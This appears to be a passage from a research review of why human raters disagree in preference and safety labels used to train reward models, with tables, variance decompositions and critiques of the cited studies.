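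The researchers developed ten categories of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
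| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other imitated the command line. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

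Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the researchers inferred causes from disputed pairs without coding undisputed pairs for comparison. Many pairs that raters agree on must also differ in length or formatting. And a difference in length doesn't show that a rater who chose the shorter response would choose it again. The categories do show that disagreement often has a plausible explanation other than carelessness.

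Pooled reward models don't reliably identify these disputes. On HelpSteer2, one model's scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most called a tie. Across several pooled models, a strongly disputed pair had a smaller gap than another pair chosen at random only 40 to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Even a perfect pooled model would have trouble identifying disputes, because a small gap can mean either that raters are split or that they agree the responses are equally good.

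Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness on prompts with more than one right answer, such as a question about the best season of the year. They asked three people to estimate how many users out of ten would prefer each response. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one right answer, but at 0.57 when it had several. The test used only 150 pairs, and the three people's estimates may be wrong.

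### Group differences in safety judgments

Disagreements about safety are harder to interpret because people who face a particular harm may notice it when others don't. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) studied how groups respond to violations of different severity. In one dataset, people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated the harm in AI-generated images from 0 to 4, while trained raters used written guidelines to mark each image safe or unsafe.

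The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well a group's ratings separate unsafe images from safe ones, and ordering, which is whether each step up the scale goes with a higher chance that the image is unsafe. A group that used ratings of 2 and 3 interchangeably could still have good discrimination, but its ordering would be poor.

The results depended on whose judgment counted as correct. When the trained raters set the standard, Latinx and East Asian groups scored lowest on ordering but similarly to other groups on discrimination. When the rest of the crowd set the standard, Black groups scored lowest on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines may have covered harms to historically marginalized groups that the crowd as a whole missed.

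A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the crowd could therefore remove the people best placed to notice certain harms. In a second dataset, of toxic online comments, LGBTQ+ groups and groups for whom religion was important also scored lower on ordering when the crowd's ratings were the standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against using these measures to exclude anyone. A low score shows that a group's ratings differ from the standard, which doesn't mean its judgment is worse.

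In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of responses to prompts about gender from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. After adjusting for other characteristics, they report that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

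These differences might not appear in preference labels, because a rater's overall strictness cancels out when they compare two responses. Group differences affect comparisons only if the groups disagree about which response is worse, and average ratings don't show whether they do.

Ali and colleagues also found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes. However, each pair had 3.1 raters on average, so keeping every rating also provided about three times as much training data. The result supports keeping individual ratings, but it doesn't show that minority opinions caused the improvement.

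### Groups and individuals

A common objection is that knowing someone's group tells you little about how that person will judge a text. Ali and colleagues' own data support this. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44 within the groups they compared, so people in the same group still disagreed a great deal.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the objection directly in *Beyond Demographics* by training a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including one on chatbot safety. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education helped somewhat, but giving it an ID number for each rater helped far more. The demographic information barely helped with raters who weren't in the training data. It had helped mainly with raters whose combination of characteristics was unique, because the combination worked as an ID number.

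Other evidence is mixed. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which characteristics such as age, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of characteristics explain substantially more than single ones. But few raters share any detailed combination, so a combination can also identify individual raters. Checking whether these combinations help predict the choices of new raters would be a stronger test.

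The objection is a good reason not to guess someone's preferences from their demographic group, but it doesn't justify pooling everyone. The rater ID helped because individuals differ in ways that carry over to new items. If anything, the objection is a reason to learn from a person's own choices.

Groups can still matter for recruitment, because even a group difference that poorly predicts individual preferences can skew the average. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another prefer short answers. Knowing a person's group lets a developer predict their preference correctly only 60% of the time. But if the groups are equally large and 90% of the raters come from the first, 58% of the pooled labels will favor short answers, compared with 50% of the population.

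### Acting on the differences

Whether an AI system should treat people differently depends on fairness and on what the system is for, so showing that people differ doesn't settle it.

One argument for representing minorities is that the same people may lose every time. Suppose 60% of users get their way on each of ten questions. The losses roughly even out if the majority is a different mix of people each time, but if it is always the same 60%, the other 40% never get their way. Anonymous labels look the same in both cases, so a developer has to record who made each choice to find out whether there is a permanent minority.

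Another argument is that the average ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 points to half the users and 1 point to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying people's scores instead of adding them ranks the first response higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Choosing between these rules is a moral judgment that the developer can't settle by collecting more preference data.

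Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people with the most extreme views gain the most influence. Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that personalized systems could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

A system can often respond to disagreement without building a profile of each user. If a prompt is ambiguous, it can ask what the user meant or answer both readings. If people differ over length, users can say what length they prefer. For refusals, a developer may want one policy for everyone, and it can still consider raters' disagreement when setting that policy.

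Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, give an example of a question with two good answers. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. A reward model trained to pick one winner may favor one date, but a good answer could explain both.

The researchers asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses were acceptable, instead of choosing the best one. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to most of the people who judged them. This mostly reflects how willing people were to accept responses, since they accepted 65% overall, and accepting at random at that rate would have produced the same result on about 80% of prompts. Still, forcing people to choose between two acceptable responses can record a disagreement where there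 is none.

Current evaluations may discourage some of these solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings of an ambiguous prompt, but only 6.9 to responses that asked the user to clarify.

Disagreements over factual errors need different treatment. If some raters prefer a response because they missed a mistake in it, a model that represents their preference faithfully will give them more responses with mistakes.

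## The case that the measurement is at fault

Averaging labels and modeling raters both assume that a label records what someone prefers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't, because raters often have to choose without having an opinion.

If raters without an opinion chose at random, their votes would cancel out, but they may follow an easy cue, such as length. Suppose 100 raters compare a short response with a long one. Twenty have an opinion, and 12 of them prefer the short response. The other 80 have no opinion, and 48 of them pick the long response because it looks more thorough. The long response wins by 56 votes to 44. Adding raters would only make that result more precise, and a rater-aware model might learn that many people prefer longer responses. If the 80 could skip the question, the short response would win by 12 votes to 8.

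### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues borrow most of their ideas from survey research and psychology. One is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People with no opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the pattern of answers a lot.

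A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. People react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. They may also choose A over B but score B higher, so ratings and comparisons can rank the same responses differently.

Constructed preferences still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. They object when the choice depends on things a model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

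Raters may also understand the question differently. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third wants advice they can act on. They could agree about which response is more informative and which more comforting, yet disagree about which is more helpful. Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance. A rater-aware model would treat this disagreement as a difference in taste, although a clearer question might remove it.

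Asking the same question again can reveal a non-attitude, because a person with no opinion has little reason to give the same answer twice. It can also reveal a constructed preference if a change in wording or order brings different considerations to mind. But it can't reveal that raters understand the question differently, because someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative will probably do so every time. To find such differences, researchers have to interview raters or look for items on which groups that otherwise judge alike give different answers.

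### Inconsistent ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

Neither dataset has planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to pair prompts that had similar meanings and that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two ratings differed by at least 15 points. That was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

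Both counts include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical prompts and responses. In the others, the rater may have liked one response better. The total of 683 is also uncertain, because a robustness check in the same paper finds 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The check probably matches prompts without requiring similar responses.

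The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers themselves say that four of the pairs are not equivalent. For example, one prompt asks how a school records students' grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. About 106 of the 240 large differences went in the direction the researchers expected.

The three pairs that they judged equivalent are better evidence. On these, 16.7% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

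| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

On the app prompts, many raters changed their ratings a great deal, but averaging worked, and the averages differ by only about one point. It didn't work on the reactor prompts, where the averages differ by 14.9 points. One asks for steps to override the controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One researcher judged these to be the same request, but the raters as a group thought the first was worse, and some of them might defend that view.

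Ratings also overstate how inconsistent preference labels are. A rater who becomes stricter between two ratings of the same item counts as inconsistent, but when a rater compares two items, the added strictness applies to both and cancels out.

### Explaining individual cases

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted the cases by likely cause.

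| Cause | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a misread response | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

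Non-attitudes make up 25 of the 44 cases (57%), but that share isn't an estimate of how common they are overall. The researchers chose only cases with inconsistent scores, so the table leaves out everyone who gave the same response similar scores.

The causes are also a matter of judgment. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer a higher or lower score. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that class. They take this pattern as support for their classes, but they had assigned cases partly by type of content. They also matched only the prompt, response and model, so the earlier conversation may have differed. A chatbot's offer to change the subject could deserve different scores in different conversations.

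### Removing inconsistent raters

Filtering out inconsistent raters reportedly flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The researchers identified these raters with an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of a rater's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, divided by the variance expected in a random set of that rater's ratings. A rater with a low ratio counts as consistent.

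The ratio can penalize careful judgment because it measures the spread of ratings across different prompts, not whether raters repeat their judgments. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 90 and every finance prompt a 10, whatever the request, has a ratio of zero. If another rater reads each request closely and separates mild ones from dangerous ones within each theme, that rater's ratio could be close to 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

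It may also explain why the "consistent" half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. People who rate everything on an alarming theme as very harmful will have both low ratios and high averages. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce from the details in the paper. In simulations that drew five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the figure. Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, whose majority labels are easy to flip. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

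Li and colleagues interpret disagreement in the same dataset as real differences in values. People who had experienced more toxicity online, for example, rated prompts as more harmful. But raters' characteristics explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of characteristics. Much of the remaining variance comes from the prompts, and the rest could reflect personal values or unstable answers.

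### Reading and listening

Whether raters read or hear a response can also affect their judgment. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses. One group of people read the responses, and another heard them in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group scored each response. The two groups preferred the same response on 53% of prompts, which is close to chance.

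That result doesn't prove that listening changed people's preferences, because much of the mismatch could come from having so few raters. On a smaller set of 30 prompts, two random halves of the same group agreed on the favorite only 54 to 56% of the time. A statistical model of the individual scores gives better evidence. Audio didn't favor either response overall, but its effect varied significantly from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 13 points in the gap between the two scores.

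The largest reversals suggest some reasons why readers and listeners disagree. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, one response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58. In another case, a response continued into an invented dialogue. Readers hardly minded, but listeners couldn't skip it and scored the response 34, against 75 for the alternative.

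These may be real preferences. A listener may want only one fact, and a developer building a voice assistant should use the listeners' scores. Collecting judgments in one form and applying them to a product that uses another would be a mistake.

Other effects are harder to defend as preferences. Both groups scored whichever response came second about 2.6 points higher. They also favored longer responses, though an increase of one standard deviation in length added 4.9 points for readers and only 3.5 for listeners.

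### The rater's state

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that working conditions also affect labels. Raters who are under sustained strain or have recently seen a lot of distressing material might start to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support.

Suppose this affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more supportive response. The overall preference for that response rises by 0.20 × 15, or 3 percentage points, however many raters take part. If the two responses would otherwise have tied, the reward model scores the supportive one about 0.12 points higher.

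Training the language model can enlarge this small lead. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, an extra lead of d multiplies the odds of the favored response by

e^(d/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, a lead of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

Checking whether raters agree might not reveal the effect of strain on their ratings, because the ratings of people who work for the same employer and read the same distressing prompts could all shift in the same direction. Having raters repeat their ratings wouldn't reveal it either if the strain lasted.

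The proposal is untested, and its numbers are illustrative. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labeling, and a direct test would need rater records that companies keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot, but it would check only whether they can reliably measure the predicted emotional style in models' responses. Broukhim and colleagues found no drift in ratings over 20 comparisons, but their sessions typically lasted less than an hour and excluded distressing content.

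### Noise models, inattention and cost

Some researchers would rather correct for raters' habits statistically than redesign the task. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply a model from educational testing to OpenAI's summarization data. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. For each step up the scale, the model assumes that

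log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = summary quality − difficulty of the criterion − rater severity − threshold for the step

The thresholds differ between raters, so the model can distinguish a harsh rater from one who avoids the ends of the scale. There must be enough overlap in the summaries the raters score, because otherwise the model can't distinguish a harsh rater from one who was given bad summaries.

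The adjustment changed the ranking of the summarization systems, but so did a simpler model with no terms for raters, and no independent measure shows which ranking is right. The adjustment would also improve preference labels less than it improves scores, because comparisons already remove most of the effect of rater severity.

A similar model for comparisons could estimate how consistent each rater is and give less weight to those who guess. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that extra noise terms don't distinguish an answer with no preference behind it from one that depends on the wording. Forced choices alone can't separate such explanations, so better noise models would need much of the extra data that Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to collect, such as repeated questions, reworded questions and an option to abstain.

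Inattention is a simpler explanation for many inconsistent ratings than the lack of an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the type of content. But someone can pass an attention check and still rush through a greeting like "Hello", and people probably pay least attention to content they find trivial. Better pay or a slower pace might help inattentive raters, but wouldn't help raters who have no opinion about the content.

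Basic checks cost little. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Adding reworded questions raises the added cost to 15 to 25%, and a full study with delayed repeats and interviews adds more than 50%.

They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That could expose a rater who guesses on everything, but with 20 repeats, the estimate of how often a rater agrees with themselves has a typical error of about 9 percentage points. The 500 repeats together would estimate the average self-agreement rate for the whole dataset to within about 2 points.

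### Repairing the question

The easiest fix is to let raters call a tie or say that they can't judge. These should be separate options, because calling a tie is itself a judgment. The question may be unclear if many raters are unsure about the same pair, but a rater who is unsure about nearly everything may be skipping work. Developers can also leave greetings out of preference data, or ask only whether a reply is acceptable.

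Sharper criteria help when raters understand the question differently. A developer can ask separately which response is more accurate, more complete and easier to understand, with examples of each, instead of asking which is more helpful. The developer can also tell raters which quality matters most when qualities conflict. This should increase agreement, but partly because the developer has made the choice for them. If users disagree about whether accuracy matters more than warmth, such an instruction hides a disagreement that separate questions would keep visible.

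A small set of repeated judgments can show which labels are stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses that used personal details about them with responses that didn't. They called a tie in 18% of the judgments that the researchers kept. Ten people judged a total of 75 pairs again three days later and favored the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

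The researchers therefore used only the "much better" labels for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 non-tie judgments. That is a lot of data to discard on the basis of 75 repeats, since chance could easily explain the difference between the two rates. A rater who moved from "slightly better" to a tie also counted as inconsistent, although that is a small change. Giving the weaker labels less weight would have kept whatever information they contain.

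## What studies have found about the sources of disagreement

Most studies that have measured the sources of disagreement collected ratings of single responses rather than choices between two, so their results don't apply directly to preference labels.

### Three people rating everything

In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) had eight language models express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for the same 290 Bangla sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving a complete set of 6,960 ratings. Each sentence corresponds to a prompt, and each model's emojis for it correspond to a response.

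The raters used the scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.014, so they agreed barely more than they would have by chance.

| Source of variation | Share of variance in ratings | Share of variance in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 29.1% | Cancels |
| Sentence | 7.3% | Cancels |
| Sentence-by-rater | 22.9% | Cancels |
| Sentence-by-system | 4.6% | 11% |
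| System-by-rater | 3.5% | 9% |
| Residual | 32.6% | 80% |

Sadab and Sakhawat report four of the shares in the middle column, and the other two follow from their analysis of variance. The last column is a rough calculation of what would remain if each rater compared two systems' emojis for the same sentence. The table leaves out the systems' overall quality because the researchers treat the eight systems as fixed.

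The sentence-by-system component is the part of the difference between responses that raters agree on, which arises because some emojis suit a sentence better than others. The system-by-rater component is a rater's stable preference for one system's output. The residual combines a rater's preference for a particular set of emojis with passing noise, and the two cannot be separated because nobody rated the same response twice.

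The three components that cancel make up 59% of the variance in these ratings, so most of the variance would not affect a preference label. Raters share little of the remaining variance. If the terms follow normal distributions, two raters choosing between two systems' emojis would agree only about 54% of the time. Raters comparing chatbot answers usually agree 70 to 80% of the time, so the percentages from these emoji ratings are a poor guide to ordinary preference data.

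### Why more sentences don't help

In the same data, a few raters' tastes can look like a difference in quality between systems. The systems' average ratings ranged from 3.33 to 3.67. To test whether such a gap could be due to chance, researchers compare the variation between systems with a measure of error, and here the result depends on which measure they use.

The usual error term is the residual, which gives an F ratio of 18.62, very strong evidence that the systems differ. But this test treats the 290 sentences as independent evidence, although the same three people rated all of them. If one rater likes a certain system's style, that system's score goes up on every sentence.

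The right measure of error for a conclusion about people in general is the system-by-rater variation. This gives a ratio of 0.59, so the systems' averages differed less than one would expect from the raters' tastes alone. Of the 28 pairs of systems, 19 differed significantly when the researchers treated sentences as the evidence, but none did when they treated raters as the evidence. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three. Claude 3 Haiku ranked first when one rater was left out and last when another was.

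These results show that this panel can't rank the systems for anyone else. The systems may still differ in quality, because a test with three raters can easily miss real differences.

The generalizability coefficient for a system's average rating shows why more sentences wouldn't help:

G = system / (system + system-by-rater/3 + sentence-by-system/290 + residual/870)

Adding sentences shrinks the last two terms, which are already tiny, but not the system-by-rater term, which is divided only by the number of raters. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate a G of 0.336, and an unlimited number of sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. Reaching 0.8 with the present 290 sentences would take 27 raters.

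Even 27 raters may be too few, because the calculation counts all the variation among the eight average ratings as real differences between systems, although some of it must come from the three raters' tastes. The standard estimate subtracts that part, which leaves nothing here. By that estimate, G is zero and no number of raters would produce a reliable ranking. There is too little data to choose between these answers.

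One easily identified taste is for more emojis. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third gave no clear bonus. Since the systems averaged between 2.6 and 5.0 emojis, the number of emojis alone could separate them by almost 0.8 points in the first rater's scores, more than twice the gap between the best and worst overall averages. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only outputs with equal numbers of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash moved from sixth place to first. A rater-aware model could learn this taste quickly, but a developer might see it as a bias to remove.

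The 29.1% for strictness is also very uncertain. With three raters, a standard 95% confidence interval for that variance component runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times it. All three raters were university-educated and of similar age, so a broader group might well differ more.

### Physicians judging medical answers

Strictness mattered much less in a larger study of experts. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of chatbots' answers to medical questions. For each judgment, a physician decided whether an answer met a stated criterion. The 34 criteria covered matters such as emergency referrals and hedging. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. For 94% of these combinations, exactly two physicians gave a judgment.

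Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variance, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the residual for the other 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the residual as a mixture of physicians' reactions to particular cases and passing noise, but it must also contain a good deal of agreement, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. If both physicians say that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, the difference between the two answers still goes into the residual.

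Two physicians judging the same case disagreed about 22% of the time, which allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.11, and the total variance was 0.181. Disagreement therefore makes up about 61% of the variance, and differences that physicians agree on make up the other 39%. The criterion can explain at most 15.8 percentage points of that 39%, so at least 23 points of the "residual" reflect consensus about particular answers.

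Much disagreement remains, and little of it comes from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of the seven most extreme physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. When the researchers added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, the share attributed to the criterion itself fell by half. This suggests that some physicians consistently interpret a criterion more strictly than others, which a comparison of overall strictness would miss.

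The best clue to the cause of disagreement came from labels that physicians had assigned to the questions in a separate process. These labels covered 8,526 of the cases.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed about twice as much when the question left out something they needed to know. This supports the view that better questions would remove some disagreement, although nobody tested that by adding the missing details. Physicians disagreed no more when medicine had no clear answer, presumably because they could agree that a response should state the uncertainty. The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

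Other predictors did worse. No two of 26 medical specialties had reliably different disagreement rates. A classifier using simple features, such as answer length, had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Classifiers using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

Disagreement that is hard to predict from the text may not be random, because two physicians may each hold a firm view that depends on their training or past cases. Borgohain and Mariathas could not test this because no physician judged the same case twice.

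### Ratings of whole conversations

For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had members of the public rate 200 conversations about which movie to watch. All the conversations were between two people, although the rating scales were designed for chatbots. After quality checks, there were 117 raters, and each rated nine conversations on 18 five-point scales. Each conversation received between four and eight ratings on every scale.

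Differences between conversations accounted for 30% of the variance in a single rating of accuracy or satisfaction, but only 12% for humanness. Averaging about five ratings gave a reliability of 0.69 for accuracy or satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. Reaching 0.8 would take about 10 raters per conversation for accuracy and 30 for humanness, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

The remaining 70 to 88% combines strictness, stable reactions to particular conversations and noise. Müller and colleagues don't report strictness separately, so these figures can't show how much of the variation a comparison would remove. They also fitted a simpler model, which gave a reliability of zero on 17 of the 18 scales, and they attribute this to differences in strictness. But both of their formulas count strictness as error, so it can't explain the gap between the two sets of estimates. Krippendorff's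 alpha, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, fits the higher estimates much better than the zeros.

In these ratings, conversations that scored well on accuracy generally scored well on usefulness and ease of use too. Müller and colleagues suspect that raters formed one overall impression and repeated it on most scales. If so, replacing one vague question with several precise ones may help less than developers hope.

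*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), an older analysis, had far more raters per conversation. In it, 252people in the United States and India rated 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Each conversation had 60 to 104 raters. The researchers combined each person's answers about a conversation into a single rating of safe, unsure or unsafe.

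Their model treats these ratings as steps on a continuous scale of perceived danger. On that scale, roughly 32% of the variance comes from differences between conversations, 28% comes from differences in raters' strictness, and 40% is residual. These shares are calculated from the published standard deviations, which appear to be in exponentiated form. The conversation and rater shares add up to about 60%, close to the 59% the paper reports.

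The rating method may exaggerate differences in strictness. Raters answered 16 to 24 safety questions about each conversation, and a single answer of "unsafe" meant the whole conversation was labeled unsafe. A rater who readily flags minor problems would therefore look very strict.

Homan and colleagues also modelled differences in how strongly raters reacted to more harmful conversations. The extra reaction to extreme rather than benign conversations had a standard deviation across raters of only about 0.2 on the underlying scale, compared with about 0.88 for strictness. Most of the stable difference between these raters would therefore cancel out if each rater compared two conversations.

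That result concerns harmfulness in general, but people may still react differently to particular content. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The model has one strictness term for each rater, so a rater's sensitivity to this particular conversation counts as residual. Part of the 40% may therefore be meaningful reactions that the model could not represent.

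### Reactions that depend on the text

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) searched for such reactions in four datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments. They considered hundreds of text features, such as the number of hateful words, along with raters' characteristics and attitudes. In their largest analysis, they tested 5,264 possible effects and combinations. They kept an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero.

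In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic affected the ratings on its own, but combinations of rater characteristics and text features sometimes did. In one dataset, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were, and hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. In another, women rated comments containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men did.

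These reactions, unlike strictness, would affect preference labels. If one response contains a hateful word and the other doesn't, an older rater may be more likely than a younger one to reject the first. A model that takes the rater's age as an input but can't combine it with the responses' wording would fail to predict this difference.

But some of the effects may not generalize. Maurer and colleagues divided the 4,309 raters in one dataset into two random halves with similar characteristics, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. The search was also broad enough to turn up some coincidences. In one dataset, Hindu raters seemed to react differently to nonstandard words, apparently because they happened to receive many of the harmless comments containing such words.

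### Judging the same thing twice

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, included some repeated judgments. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each of 90 pairs had three raters. Each person also saw three of their pairs a second time, with the responses in the opposite order and at least 12 other items in between.

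| Scale | Same rating on repeat | Within one point on repeat | Two raters within one point | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 78.1% | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 81.5% | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 84.1% | 0.61 |

Raters were more consistent with themselves than with one another. The difference was clearest on the meaning scale, where raters usually repeated their exact rating but alpha between raters was only 0.33. This suggests that they had stable but different ideas of what makes two answers similar. The evidence is limited because each scale had only 24 repeats and raters may have remembered their earlier answers from the same session. Judging similarity is also a different task from choosing the better response.

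Even experts can be inconsistent over longer periods. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2017 study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. When a pathologist had first diagnosed atypia, a borderline abnormality, the second diagnosis matched only 53% of the time. From this, they suggest that passing noise might make up 20 to 40% of the residual in the medical data. This estimate is a guess, since diagnosing a borderline biopsy is very different from checking a chatbot's answer against a criterion.

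For preference labels, the most direct evidence is the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. The formula for the residual, 2(1 − S), needs only same-rater agreement (S), so it can be applied to these results:

| First choice | Same response preferred again | 95% confidence interval | Implied residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–75% | 0.83 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 0.52 |
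| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 0.64 |

Taken at face value, the results imply that 64% of the variance in these labels did not recur after three days, leaving 36% for the consensus and stable differences between people combined. The confidence interval for the share that did not recur, based on all 75 comparisons, runs from 45% to 86%. The true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons came from only ten people.

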